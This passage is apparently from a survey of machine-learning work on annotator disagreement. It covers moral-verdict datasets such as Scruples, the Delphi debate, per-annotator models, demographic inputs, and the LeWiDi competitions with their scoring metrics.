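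They reduced the anecdotes to two classes, so their scores cannot be compared with the five-class results. They also did not train the same models on majority labels, so although their experiment shows that fine-tuning on these data helps a little, it does not show that the vote distributions were responsible.

*ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) uses Scruples only as a test with one correct answer per story. It compared ten ways of prompting four language models released in 2025 and scored them on the five-class labels. The best accuracy was 66%, from Claude Sonnet 4 with a few worked examples. Always answering "other" would be right about 69% of the time on the original development set and 67% on the test set, so if the paper used a sample with a similar mix of labels, even the best prompt did no better than a constant answer. The model may still have understood something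 about the stories, because single-label scoring counts it as wrong if it sides with the seven readers who blamed the friend's silent confidant instead of the eight who didn't.

### A community's opinion as a moral standard

The objection that a popular verdict may still be morally wrong became prominent with Delphi, a language model that answers moral questions. Jiang and colleagues describe it in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). They trained it on several datasets, including Dilemmas, whose labels they reversed so that the model picks the more acceptable of two actions. They presented Delphi as a model of descriptive ethics, not as a source of moral truth.

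Talat and colleagues reject this defence in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). They argue that a moral judgment is by nature a statement of how someone ought to act. A varied sample of people's judgments could be useful for descriptive ethics, but a system that judges new situations is normative, whatever its makers intend. They note that Jiang and colleagues themselves list "judge" as the final stage of a machine ethics system.

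Lourie and colleagues had made a more limited claim for Scruples. They said they aimed to predict how a community would react to a situation, and they left others to decide which norms a system should follow. They also warned that one community's norms may be inappropriate for another and asked developers to consider this before deploying a model.

This reply is sound as far as the prediction task goes. Whether 47% of the forum's readers would blame someone for keeping quiet about a friend's affair is a factual question, and a model can answer it correctly without endorsing either side. Keeping the distribution makes the output easier to read as a report about people, such as "about half of these readers would blame you." If the model is trained on majority labels and shows only the top answer, the output becomes "you are not in the wrong," which sounds like a ruling.

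But the reply does not cover every use of the model. A developer who trains an assistant to give advice in proportion to these votes has decided that the forum's commenters, or the workers who passed an agreement check, are the right people to consult. That decision needs a moral or political argument, and a lower cross-entropy is not one. The label "descriptive" does not excuse a poor sample either, because a description of what "people" think is inaccurate if it covers only those who chose to comment on one English-language forum over six months.

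## Models that predict each annotator separately

Annotator models take a text and an annotator as input and predict the label that this annotator would choose. They use information about who cast each vote, which soft labels leave out.

These models predict individual labels better than a model that gives everyone the same answer, as long as each annotator has labelled enough items. There is little evidence that they predict the overall split among annotators better than models trained on soft labels. On moral data, one experiment found a large gain for moral-content labels, but the evidence on moral verdicts is more limited.

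### The case against outvoting annotators

*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) gives two main reasons for modelling annotators separately. One is that majority voting discards minority views. Values and experience affect how people label abuse, and the people who know most about a kind of abuse may be few. In a study the paper cites, annotators from the communities discussed in gang-related tweets drew on their own experience and judged aggression differently from graduate students. Such annotators are rare on general crowdwork platforms, so the majority would outvote them wherever they differed. Soft labels help only a little, because if these annotators cast 5% of the votes, their dissent moves the average soft label by at most 0.05.

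The other reason is that majority labels can be inconsistent even when every annotator is consistent. Suppose 6 of 18 annotators always consider a certain phrase hateful, the other 12 never do, and three randomly chosen annotators judge each post. About 25% of the posts with the phrase then get the majority label "hate speech", and two such posts get opposite labels 37% of the time. Soft labels for these posts also vary from 0 to 1, depending on who judged them. A model trained with annotator identities can explain this variation, which is noise to any other model.

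### One model per person, or one output per person

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues compared three designs with a model trained on majority labels. All of them use BERT to turn a text into 768 numbers and a final layer to turn those numbers into a prediction.

- The ensemble trains a separate copy of BERT for each annotator, using only that person's labels.
- The multi-label model has one BERT and one final layer, with one output per annotator. Each output is the probability that this person would answer yes.
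- The multi-task model also has one BERT, but each annotator gets their own small final layer, called a head.

Most annotators have labelled only some of the items, so the loss for the shared models counts only the labels that exist:

L = −Σ_i Σ_{j in A(i)} log q_j(y_ij | x_i).

Here A(i) is the set of annotators who labelled item i, y_ij is the label that annotator j gave it, and q_j is the prediction from annotator j's output head. Training on a post with three labels updates the shared part of the network and only those three annotators' heads. If all the heads had the same weights, this loss would equal the summed-vote loss, so the multi-task model amounts to training on every vote with extra parameters for each annotator.

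For yes-or-no labels, the multi-label and multi-task models can represent the same predictions, because a softmax over two scores depends only on their difference. Any difference in the models' results must come from how training proceeds or from chance.

To predict the majority label of a new post, all three designs take a majority vote over every annotator's predicted label.

### Results on hate speech and emotions

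The Gab Hate Corpus contains 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators judged whether posts were hate speech. Each post received about three labels, and each annotator labeled an average of 4,807 posts. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues ran five rounds of five-fold cross-validation. The F1 scores below are for the "hate speech" class.

| Model | Precision, majority label | Recall, majority label | F1, majority label | F1, individual labels | Training time (minutes) |
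|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 49.5 | 68.8 | 57.3 | not reported | 20.5 |
| Ensemble | 64.0 | 46.1 | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158.4 |
| Multi-label | 66.0 | 50.2 | 56.9 | 60.7 | 22.8 |
| Multi-task | 59.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22.3 |

The multi-task model predicted majority labels 2.2 points better than the model trained on them. Part of this gap may come from the cut-off for calling a post hateful. Judging by its recall and precision, the majority-trained model flagged about 39% more posts than the annotators' majorities did, so a stricter cut-off might have raised its F1. The ensemble did worst, probably because each of its models learned from only one annotator's labels.

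The 63.2 for individual labels and the 57.3 for majority labels are not comparable because the tasks differ. A fair comparison would also test the majority-trained model on individual labels, but the paper does not include that test.

The second dataset was GoEmotions, in which 82 annotators marked emotions in Reddit comments. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues treated each of six emotions as a separate yes-or-no task. They then repeated the experiment with the 53 annotators who had each labelled more than 1,000 comments.

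| Emotion | Majority-trained, 82 annotators | Multi-task, 82 annotators | Majority-trained, 53 annotators | Multi-task, 53 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 40.4 | 39.0 | 42.0 | 42.8 |
| Disgust | 38.8 | 38.3 | 37.7 | 35.8 |
| Fear | 59.0 | 55.0 | 57.7 | 58.6 |
| Joy | 47.8 | 49.5 | 47.5 | 46.3 |
| Sadness | 49.2 | 50.4 | 47.6 | 48.0 |
| Surprise | 41.0 | 39.0 | 39.4 | 40.2 |
| Average | 46.0 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 45.3 |

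With all 82 annotators, the multi-task model did better on two emotions and worse on four. With the 53 prolific annotators, it did better on four, but the averages were the same and the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The weaker results with all 82 annotators were due to sparse data. Annotators marked fear in only 1.6% of cases on average and joy in 4.0%, so some heads had no positive examples to learn from. Modeling annotators separately therefore produced a modest gain in predicting majority labels for hate speech and no gain for emotions.

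Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues think the main advantage is being able to measure uncertainty. If k of the 18 heads predict "hate speech", the variance of the predictions is (k/18)(1 − k/18), at most 0.25. On the Gab posts, this variance correlated better with the annotators' actual disagreement than two standard measures did: the majority-trained model's own probability, and Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the output changes. The multi-task model also did better on all six emotions, except for joy with the full set of annotators.

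The standard measures were a weak baseline because they came from a network trained on majority labels. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues also trained the same kind of network to predict the amount of disagreement directly, without using annotators' identities, which is a better control. Its predictions correlated at 0.47 with the actual disagreement, about the same as those of the multi-label and multi-task models, so predicting which posts divide people did not require modelling each person.

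The variance was also higher when the multi-task model got the majority label wrong, averaging 0.170 compared with 0.049 when it was right. A platform could therefore send high-variance posts to a human moderator.

### Moral concerns in tweets

Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, applied this idea to the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, which has 35,108 tweets on seven topics. The corpus is based on Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into five foundations (authority, care, fairness, loyalty and purity), each with a virtue and a vice, such as care and harm. Twenty-three trained annotators marked which concerns the tweets expressed, with three or four annotators for most tweets. Ren and colleagues trained a separate model for each foundation to predict whether a given annotator would choose the virtue, the vice or neither.

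Their bias-only variant computes three scores from the text and adds three numbers that belong to the annotator:

score(c) for annotator j = text score(c) + B(j, c).

Suppose the model predicts a 24% chance of "care", 9% of "harm" and 67% of neither from the text alone. For an annotator with biases of +1, 0 and −1 for these labels, the chances become 67%, 9% and 24%. On every tweet, this annotator's odds of choosing "care" over neither are 7.4 times higher than the text-only prediction. The biases describe how readily a person uses each label, but not which texts they interpret differently from others. With 23 annotators and three classes, they add only 69 parameters. A penalty keeps the average bias near zero.

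The linear variant compresses BERT's output to 256 numbers and then gives each annotator their own layer of 771 parameters. It is close to the multi-task design and can learn that someone sees loyalty in tweets about the military but not in tweets about protests.

Ren and colleagues compared both with a BERT model trained on the same individual labels but without annotator identities. As argued earlier, that model has the same target as soft-label training with summed votes. The table gives macro F1 on individual labels for tweets not used in training.

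| Foundation | Labels marking virtue or vice | Text only | Bias-only | Linear | Gain from linear | Gain as share of distance to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 14.4% | 57.3 | 64.6 | 71.3 | 14.0 | 33% |
| Care | 20.4% | 67.4 | 70.2 | 75.1 | 7.7 | 24% |
| Fairness | 19.2% | 69.7 | 71.1 | 74.9 | 5.2 | 17% |
| Loyalty | 13.6% | 62.1 | 64.3 | 70.0 | 7.9 | 21% |
| Purity | 9.3% | 56.3 | 62.7 | 72.9 | 16.6 | 38% |

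Overall, macro F1 rose from 62.6 with the text-only model to 66.8 with the bias-only variant and 72.8 with the linear one. (The five bias-only scores average 66.6, not 66.8.) The improvement of about ten points is large, but the text-only model was at a disadvantage because it must give every annotator the same answer, so it gets at least one of them wrong whenever they disagree.

The result does show that much of the disagreement is systematic, since random errors such as misclicks can't be predicted from the annotator's identity. But systematic disagreement isn't necessarily moral. An annotator who never uses the purity labels because they misunderstood the instructions is just as predictable as one who has a considered view of what purity means.

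The linear variant did worse when Ren and colleagues used it to predict aggregated labels. They averaged the predictions for all 23 annotators and took the top class. With this method, the bias-only variant roughly matched a BERT model trained on aggregated labels, but the linear variant scored substantially lower. They explain that the average includes unreliable predictions for annotators who never saw tweets of that kind. They take the drop as a warning that good scores on aggregated labels can hide differences between people. The drop is also a reason for caution about using the linear variant to predict how a whole panel would divide, since that requires reliable predictions for everyone on it.

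### Are authority, loyalty and purity more contested?

Ren and colleagues found that modelling annotators individually brought larger gains for authority, loyalty and purity than for care and fairness. Psychologists call the first group "binding" foundations and the second "individualising" ones. Fewer people endorse the binding foundations than the individualising ones, which have support across the political spectrum. The annotators also agreed less on the binding foundations. Ren and colleagues conclude that these foundations gain more because they are more ambiguous. If that is right, it would support the idea that keeping disagreement helps most where morality is most contested.

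Loyalty does not fit this explanation well. Its gain of 7.9 points was only slightly larger than the 7.7 for care, and it was a smaller share of the distance to a perfect score. The pattern depends almost entirely on authority and purity.

Class frequency is another possible explanation. Annotators used the binding labels less often, and classifiers usually score lower on rare classes, which leaves more room for improvement. But frequency cannot be the full explanation, because loyalty is slightly rarer than authority and gained only slightly more than half as much.

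Authority and purity also had the lowest text-only scores. Their gains are still the largest when measured as a share of the distance to 100, at 33% and 38%. But disagreement would also lower text-only scores, since one answer cannot match people who choose different labels. The data do not clearly separate foundations that people dispute from those that are hard to detect in a short tweet.

Ren and colleagues replaced the learned biases with each annotator's label frequencies, divided by the frequencies in the whole dataset. Someone who marks a virtue in 12% of tweets when the average is 4% gets a factor of 3. The model performed about as well as before. The bias-only variant, which accounts for about 40% of the total gain and about half of the gain for authority, therefore needs only a count of how often each person uses each label.

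Ren and colleagues reply that the learned biases must contain more structure than the frequencies because the two differ numerically. This difference is weak evidence that the structure matters, since it did not improve the predictions.

Even the frequencies are hard to interpret, because the annotators did not all label the same topics. Many pairs of annotators had few or no tweets in common, and the annotators formed separate clusters. An annotator may use the "purity" label often because they readily see purity in tweets or because many of the tweets they were given contained religious language. The model can detect some of these topic differences from the text, but probably not all.

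Comparing people within a cluster reduces the problem. Ren and colleagues looked at four annotators who had seen similar tweets. Two had similar biases on care, both favouring "harm" over "care", but opposite biases on fairness, which one often marked as absent and the other often saw. This looks like a real difference between the two people, though it could still come from how each understood the instructions. Ren and colleagues did not have the annotators' demographics or answers to a moral values questionnaire, which could have helped settle the question.

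### Predicting one person's moral verdicts

Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization*, used moral verdicts from r/AmItheAsshole, the forum that Scruples also draws on. They treated each commenter as an annotator and kept those with more than five verdicts, which left about 13,000 people and 210,000 verdicts, or 16 per person on average. The task was to predict from a post's title whether a given commenter would blame the poster.

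They tried several ways of representing a person. The simplest was an arbitrary ID. Others used the person's comments on other posts, either averaged into one list of numbers or placed in front of the title, a method called priming. They also split the data three ways, to test on people and posts seen in training, on new people, or on new posts.

| Information about the person | Accuracy, both familiar | Accuracy, new people | Accuracy, new posts |
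|---|---|---|---|
| ID only | 85.1% | 84.3% | 66.7% |
| Average of their comments | 86.1% | 86.0% | 66.5% |
| Sample of their comments (priming) | 83.9% | 70.2% | 69.6% |
| None (always "not to blame") | 70% | 70% | 71% |

The model succeeded mostly by learning what readers in general thought of each familiar post, which it could do from other people's verdicts on the same title. The ID-only model was right 84.3% of the time about new people, almost as often as about familiar ones, even though an ID that was not in the training data contains no information about the person.

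On new posts, every method was less accurate than always answering "not to blame". Macro F1 was 53 to 56, slightly above the chance level of about 50, so the models had learned something. But the comparison doesn't include a model that reads the title without information about the annotator, so it doesn't show how much of the gain over chance came from knowing who was judging.

Plepi and colleagues also report that personalisation helps more when the people in conflict are close. For the models that used averaged comments, macro F1 on new posts was 59.2 for strangers and colleagues, 62.1 for friends and partners, and 65.7 for family (averaged over posts). The comparison has no text-only control, so it can't rule out a simpler explanation, that verdicts on family conflicts are easier to predict with or without personalisation. The ID-only model showed the same pattern.

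A related experiment did include that control. The models could read the comment itself, with the explicit verdict removed, and had to infer the verdict. On new posts, a text-only model was right 83.0% of the time, compared with 84.2% for the best personalised model.

Results are better for people who have given many verdicts. *SOLAR* (Lee and Goldwasser, 2025) selected the forum's eight most active commenters, each with between 1,782 and 2,857 verdicts. The 18,669 verdicts covered 17,432 different situations, so a model could seldom rely on having seen the same post before. *SOLAR* gave GPT-4o different sets of past comments as examples and asked it to predict whether each commenter would find the behaviour in a new post acceptable.

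| Examples given to GPT-4o | Macro F1, all eight people | Macro F1, two most lenient people |
|---|---|---|
| Comments by random users | 72.2 | 64.5 |
| Random comments by the same person | 75.0 | 73.3 |
| The person's comments on five similar situations | 76.8 | 72.9 |
| The same, with opposite verdicts included | 77.4 | 74.4 |
| The person's comments on similar conflicts of values | 78.1 | 73.1 |

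Information about the person raised scores by up to six points. The best smaller model fine-tuned on one person's verdicts scored 70.9, lower than GPT-4o scored when given random users' comments.

Much of the benefit may again come from knowing how often each person condemns behaviour. The two most lenient people found the behaviour unacceptable less than 8% of the time. For them, random comments on unrelated posts raised the score by almost nine points, and more relevant comments raised it by at most one point more. For all eight people together, though, relevant comments raised the score about three points more than random ones, which suggests that the model also learned something about the kinds of behaviour each person objects to.

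The last row shows the result of Lee and Goldwasser's main proposal. They used a language model to identify which values conflicted in each situation, such as a partner's needs and personal freedom, and which one the commenter had favoured. Selecting examples this way was only 0.6 points better than selecting similar situations with opposite verdicts, and it was slightly worse for the two lenient people. The experiment is good evidence that people's past verdicts partly predict their later ones, but weaker evidence that a list of values explains those verdicts.

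### Annotators who labelled only a few items

Most datasets do not have thousands of labels per person. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues, 2023) tested how well separate heads work when labels are sparse. The study used two sets of tweets labelled for offensiveness or toxicity, and one set of social media replies labelled for irony by 74 annotators, who each judged about 200 replies.

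Their alternative gives each annotator a learned embedding, which the model adds to the embedding of the text. All annotators share a single final layer. They also penalise large annotator embeddings and use an extra loss that pulls annotators together when they choose the same label and pushes them apart when they do not.

If the final layer is linear, as the description suggests, this model is equivalent to Ren and colleagues' bias-only variant. With text embedding e, annotator embedding f and layer weights W, the scores are W(e + f) = We + Wf. The term Wf does not depend on the text, so it shifts an annotator's scores by the same amount for every text. The model therefore has few effective parameters to estimate per annotator, which helps when labels are scarce.

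Mokhberian and colleagues scored the models in two ways. The annotator-level score averages a model's F1 for each annotator, so someone with 20 labels counts as much as someone with 2,000. The pooled score combines all the labels.

| Dataset and score | Majority-trained | Separate heads | Annotator embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets, annotator-level | 66.8 | 61.9 | 69.7 |
| Offensive tweets, pooled | 72.0 | 74.2 | 77.4 |
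| Irony, annotator-level | 58.6 | 57.3 | 59.7 |
| Irony, pooled | 60.2 | 66.8 | 66.2 |
| Toxic tweets, annotator-level | 68.6 | 66.6 | 71.1 |
| Toxic tweets, pooled | 72.0 | 77.7 | 80.0 |

This table includes the control that the Gab experiment lacked. Separate heads beat the majority-trained model on the pooled labels but did worse on the annotator-level score in all three datasets. So for annotators with few labels, a poorly trained head can predict their answers less accurately than the majority opinion does. Annotator embeddings avoided this problem, although the differences on irony were about as large as the variation between runs.

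The results agree with those on the moral tweets. Ren and colleagues' annotators labelled about 5,600 tweets each on average, enough for individual layers to learn more than a constant shift. The constant shift worked better when each person had provided a few hundred labels. If most people contribute only a few labels, soft labels may be the only practical choice.

### Grouping annotators by agreement

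Another way to deal with sparse labels is to pool annotators who tend to agree. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) measured the agreement between each pair of annotators on the items both had labelled, then grouped the annotators with k-means clustering. They set the number of clusters to the smallest number of labels on any item, usually three. In a set of Nigerian Pidgin tweets, for example, they sorted 11 annotators into clusters of three, three and five. They then took a majority vote within each cluster and trained models to predict each cluster's label instead of each annotator's.

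The tests covered 40 datasets on sentiment, emotion and hate speech in 18 languages, most of them African. Fifteen of the datasets had enough annotators to need clustering. In 11 of those 15, the multi-task model predicted majority labels better with clusters than with individual annotators.

The reported advantage over majority-vote training is less reliable because some of the majority-trained models had failed. On the Gab Hate Corpus, the majority-trained model had a macro F1 of 47.4, compared with 73.6 for clusters. About 91% of the posts are not hate speech, so a model that always answers "not hate speech" would score about 47.5. The majority-trained baselines for Nigerian Pidgin and Mozambican Portuguese sentiment also match the score of a model that always gives the same answer. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues also trained a majority-vote model on Gab, and its precision and recall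 imply a macro F1 of about 76. That is higher than any result in the newer comparison, though the two studies split the data differently.

Belay and colleagues scored every model only against majority labels, so their results do not show whether clusters preserve minority views. The method could easily lose those views, because a dissenter in a cluster of five is outvoted there, and the other two clusters may then outvote that cluster.

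Lower storage and computing needs are a good reason to choose clusters over ensembles. A separate copy of the model for each of the 11 Pidgin annotators would take up about 25 gigabytes, compared with 7 for three clusters. They are a weaker reason to choose clusters over separate heads, which added less than two minutes to a 20-minute training run on Gab. A two-class head on BERT has only 1,538 parameters, so 8,000 heads would add about 12 million to a network of 110 million. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues worry that heads would require too much computation with thousands of annotators, but having too few labels per head would usually be a problem sooner.

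### Does demographic information help?

A model that relies on an annotator's ID cannot tailor its predictions to a new person. Demographics might help if people of the same age, gender, race and education label texts alike. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics*, using five datasets about intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, chatbot safety and sentiment, with 2,614 annotators in total. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open language model, to predict individual ratings. They gave the model the text alone, with the annotator's demographics, with an ID number, or with both, and trained each version 30 times.

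For new texts labeled by annotators in the training data, giving the model annotator demographics improved macro F1 somewhat, and giving it annotator IDs improved it much more. Adding demographics to the IDs made no difference. Neither input helped for annotators who weren't in the training data.

To find out why demographics had helped at all, Orlikowski and colleagues compared annotators whose combination of the four attributes was unique in the dataset with those who had the most common combinations. Demographics produced a large gain for the first group and no consistent gain for the second. The model had apparently used rare profiles as substitutes for IDs, without learning how people of a certain age or race tend to rate texts. The annotators all lived in the United States, so the study could not test differences between countries, which might be more useful. Orlikowski and colleagues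 also mention a contrary result by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), who found that demographics improved predictions and IDs made them worse.

Models with IDs also came closer to the real distribution of ratings on texts that divided annotators, while the inputs made little difference on texts with more agreement. This is the most direct evidence that identifying the annotators improves the predicted distribution. It is less conclusive if Orlikowski and colleagues built each predicted distribution from one predicted rating per annotator, because a text-only model gives every annotator the same rating and so always predicts full agreement. A stronger test would use the text-only model's output probabilities, which should be close to the actual shares if the model was trained on every individual rating.

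### Whose predicted labels count

Annotator models do not by themselves protect annotators in the minority. If a platform takes a majority vote over the heads, as Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues did in their tests, those annotators are still outvoted, but after training instead of before it. The researchers also warn that developers could give less weight to heads that often disagree with the majority, which might improve accuracy on majority labels while excluding the dissenters completely. Because the models record individual preferences, they can also threaten annotators' privacy, especially when the pool is small and the subject is sensitive.

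These models let a platform decide later whose labels to count. With separate heads for the six people who judged the Brexit tweets, it could compare the average prediction for the three Muslim immigrants with that for the control group. In a larger and less balanced pool, it could give the two groups equal weight. A soft label does not allow this. But Orlikowski and colleagues' results suggest that three heads are a poor guide to how other Muslim immigrants would judge the same tweets. To represent a group, a platform needs labels from many of its members, whatever architecture it uses. To predict a new individual's judgments, it needs labels from that person, although Ren and colleagues point to work by Golazizian and colleagues (2024) that adapts such models to a new annotator from a few labels.

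## The Learning with Disagreements competitions

Learning with Disagreements, or LeWiDi, is a series of public competitions on data with several annotators per item. Many teams work on the same data, and the organisers score their predictions on items whose labels the teams have not seen. The first two of the three competitions were part of SemEval, a yearly set of competitions in language processing, and the third accompanied a workshop on perspectivism. Teams predicted disagreement much better than the organisers' simple baselines, but this is weak evidence for training on label distributions, because the teams' systems also differed in language model, extra data and tuning.

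| Edition | What annotators judged | Votes per item | Main score for distributions | Teams with results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Parts of speech, first mentions, humour, two sets of photographs | 2.5 to 51 on average | Cross-entropy | 1 |
| 2023 | Hate speech, misogyny, abuse of chatbots, offensiveness | 2 to 8 | Cross-entropy | 30 |
| 2025 | Sarcasm, irony, paraphrase, inference | 1 to 21 | Manhattan or Wasserstein distance | 15 |

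There is no sign of a fourth edition in 2026. The LeWiDi website still lists the third as the newest, and the programme for the May 2026 NLPerspectives workshop includes papers, a talk and a panel but no competition.

### 2021: one entrant and a useful control

*SemEval-2021 Task 12* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) describes the first edition. Annotators for its five datasets labelled the part of speech of words in tweets, decided whether a phrase refers to something already mentioned in a document, picked the funnier of two short texts, and classified photographs from LabelMe (outdoor scenes) and CIFAR-10H. More than 100 groups signed up, but only one submitted predictions for the official evaluation. The organisers later suggested that their own models had been too hard to beat, or that too few teams could handle both text and images.

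Those models are the most informative part of the competition. On four of the tasks, Uma and colleagues trained the same model once on majority labels and once on soft labels. They scored both versions against the correct answers using F1 and against soft labels using cross-entropy.

| Task | F1, majority labels | F1, soft labels | Cross-entropy, majority labels | Cross-entropy, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
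| Parts of speech | 0.753 | 0.767 | 2.263 | 1.084 |
| First mentions | 0.906 | 0.928 | 0.397 | 0.273 |
| LabelMe photographs | 0.806 | 0.833 | 2.833 | 1.691 |
| CIFAR-10H photographs | 0.646 | 0.698 | 2.610 | 1.052 |

Soft labels did better on both scores in all four tasks. Each task has an accepted correct answer, so the higher F1 means that the minority votes helped models predict it. This benefit is different from representing people who hold opposing views.

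The drop in cross-entropy is harder to interpret because the soft labels in the test data were not always plain vote shares. For parts of speech and LabelMe, Uma and colleagues converted the votes with a softmax function. If they applied it to the vote counts, three unanimous votes for "forest" among LabelMe's eight categories became 0.74 for "forest" and 0.04 for each of the others. A model trained on such labels learns to assign some probability to the other categories even when annotators were unanimous, much as it would with label smoothing, and this lowers its cross-entropy on test labels converted the same way.

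The rankings are weak evidence about training targets, as the only entry shows. On CIFAR-10H, Osei-Brefo, Markchom and Liang, in *UOR at SemEval-2021 Task 12*, trained a stronger network on majority labels, using a newer optimisation method. It reached an F1 of 0.769 and a cross-entropy of 0.827, beating the organisers' soft-label model on both. Changing the network and optimiser raised F1 by 12 points over the organisers' majority-trained model, while switching to soft labels had raised it by five. The team also presents its methods as ways to handle noise and errors from non-expert annotators, and does not treat disagreement as valuable in itself.

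### 2023: a ranking by cross-entropy

The second edition used only subjective judgments of text. It included the Brexit tweets, the chatbot conversations, the tweets chosen to elicit disagreement, and 943 Arabic tweets that three people had labelled for misogyny and sexism. The three described themselves as a conservative man, a moderate woman and a liberal woman. Leonardelli and colleagues ranked teams by cross-entropy and reported F1 only as extra information.

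| Dataset | Votes per item | Items with full agreement | Best cross-entropy | Official baseline | Constant vote share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brexit tweets, hate speech | 6 | 69% | 0.235 | 2.715 | 0.39 |
| Arabic tweets, misogyny | 3 | 65% | 0.469 | 8.908 | 0.68 |
| Chatbot conversations, abuse | 2 to 8 | 86% | 0.185 | 3.484 | 0.45 |
| Divisive tweets, offensiveness | 5 | 42% | 0.472 | 7.385 | 0.65 |

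The official baseline gives every item the dataset's most common label with a probability of 100%. Any vote for the other label would make its score infinite, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the scoring formula adds a billionth to each probability. *SafeWebUH at SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Shahriar and Solorio, 2023) gives this formula. The natural logarithm of a billionth is about −20.7, so the baseline's score is 20.7 times the share of votes for the less common label. Its score of 2.715 on the Brexit tweets therefore means that about 13% of the votes were for "hate speech".

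A fairer baseline would predict this 13% for every tweet and score 0.39 (last column of the table). Almost every team beat the official baseline, but 10 of the 25 teams that entered the Brexit dataset did no better than 0.39. One of them, Nitrogen_pump, scored 0.391 and had the same F1 as the official baseline, so it had probably learned little more than the average vote share. The best teams clearly beat the constant prediction on all four datasets.

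Cross-entropy scores can't be compared directly between datasets, because the lowest possible score is the entropy of the votes, which varies by dataset. The best scores on the Arabic tweets and the divisive tweets are almost identical, at 0.469 and 0.472. Based on the proportions of split votes, the entropy is about 0.22 for the Arabic tweets and 0.34 for the divisive ones. Subtracting the entropy from each score gives KL divergences of about 0.25 and 0.13, so predictions for the Arabic tweets were roughly twice as far from the votes. Teams had only 657 Arabic tweets to train on, compared with 6,592 divisive ones, which may be enough to explain the difference.

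### Soft labels at the top and bottom of the ranking

Nearly all the teams trained on data that included disagreement. The two highest-ranked teams, Duxy and chencheng498, trained on soft labels, but so did some of the lowest-ranked. Results also varied among teams that used separate outputs for each annotator, with two of them scoring 0.756 and 2.992 on the Brexit tweets. How a team implemented its method evidently mattered a great deal. None of the seven best teams wrote a paper about its system, and Leonardelli and colleagues have only partial descriptions of three of them, so it is unknown how much soft labels contributed to the top teams' success.

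Shahriar and Solorio compared a BERT model trained on soft labels with a set of separate BERT models, one for each annotator, whose outputs they averaged. They report that the separate models reduced cross-entropy from 0.309 to 0.169 on the Brexit tweets and from 0.575 to 0.268 on the Arabic ones.

These results are probably too good to be true. Both would have won by a wide margin, while the team's submitted soft-label models finished ninth and eleventh. With extra information about the annotators, the reported score on the Brexit tweets fell to 0.083. But at least one of the six annotators dissented on 31% of those tweets, and even a 5–1 vote has an entropy of 0.45, so the lowest possible average should be about 0.14. The published formula has only one term per item, so Shahriar and Solorio may have left one of the two classes out of some scores. The ranking reverses on F1, where soft labels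 beat separate models by 0.887 to 0.881 on the Brexit tweets and by 0.759 to 0.721 on the Arabic tweets.

The same annotators had also labelled each Brexit tweet for aggressiveness and offensiveness, and the organisers supplied these labels with the test items. Adding them improved the soft-label model's score from 0.309 to 0.279. Leonardelli and colleagues observed that systems generally did better when they used such additional labels or information about annotators, but a platform judging a new post would not have them.

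### Majority labels on divided items

Leonardelli and colleagues grouped the test items by how much the annotators agreed and examined the predictions of the 14 best systems. On items with 40% to 60% agreement, the systems got the majority label wrong 46% of the time, close to chance.

This doesn't mean the systems misunderstood the texts. Suppose 55% of people would call a certain kind of tweet offensive, and five annotators vote on each. Whenever the vote is 3–2, the chance that the majority chose "offensive" is exactly 55%. A model that predicted the whole population's opinion perfectly would still get the majority label wrong for 45% of the tweets with a 3–2 vote. The 46% is therefore better evidence that majority labels are a poor test on divided items than that the models are poor.

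Hard and soft scores could also differ sharply for the same system. The team Lon-eå had the best F1 on the Arabic tweets, but its cross-entropy was 0.666, barely better than the 0.68 for a constant prediction. Its system was good at picking the majority label but poor at predicting the size of the majority. The team had tried to exploit the limited set of shares that three annotators can produce, which are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

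### The iLab team's objection

One team, iLab, gave each annotator a separate output, arguing that the views of minority annotators can still disappear when a model learns to match an aggregate label or a distribution. In the Arabic dataset, for example, if only the liberal woman finds one tweet sexist and only the conservative man finds another sexist, both tweets have a soft label of 1/3. A model's cross-entropy score is therefore the same whether or not it has learned which annotator objects to which tweet.

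iLab finished twentieth. A low rank in a competition that scored only averages does not refute the objection, but the team's F1 scores were also low, at 55 on the Arabic tweets compared with about 83 for the leaders. Keeping the annotators separate did not, in this case, produce a good model of their views. The team attributed its weak result on the chatbot conversations to the way it calculated the loss, which was meant to preserve every annotator's perspective.

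### Why the organisers replaced cross-entropy

When cross-entropy is the competition score, a model that gets the majority answer wrong can beat one that gets it right, even if both are about equally far from the annotators' label distribution. Two thirds of the annotators labelled the Brexit tweet about an "invasion" as "not hate speech". A model that gives this answer a probability of 0.90 overestimates the share of annotators who chose it by 0.23 and has a cross-entropy of 0.84. A model that gives it 0.43, and so gets the majority answer wrong, underestimates the share by about the same amount but scores better, at 0.75.

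A single confident mistake can also decide a team's rank. The Arabic test set has 145 tweets. If a system gave zero probability to the answer that all three annotators chose for one tweet, its average would rise by 20.7/145, or 0.14. With that increase, a joint winner with 0.469 would have fallen to twelfth place.

Rizzi, Leonardelli and colleagues (2024), in *Soft metrics for evaluation with disagreements*, compared possible scores and found that cross-entropy sometimes leads to paradoxical results. Manhattan distance and Euclidean distance behaved more intuitively, at least with two classes. The 2025 organisers adopted the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between predicted and actual shares:

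D(p, q) = Σ |p(c) − q(c)|.

For the Brexit tweet, both models have a distance of 0.23 + 0.23 = 0.47. The distance cannot exceed 2, so one bad prediction among 145 adds at most 0.014 to the average.

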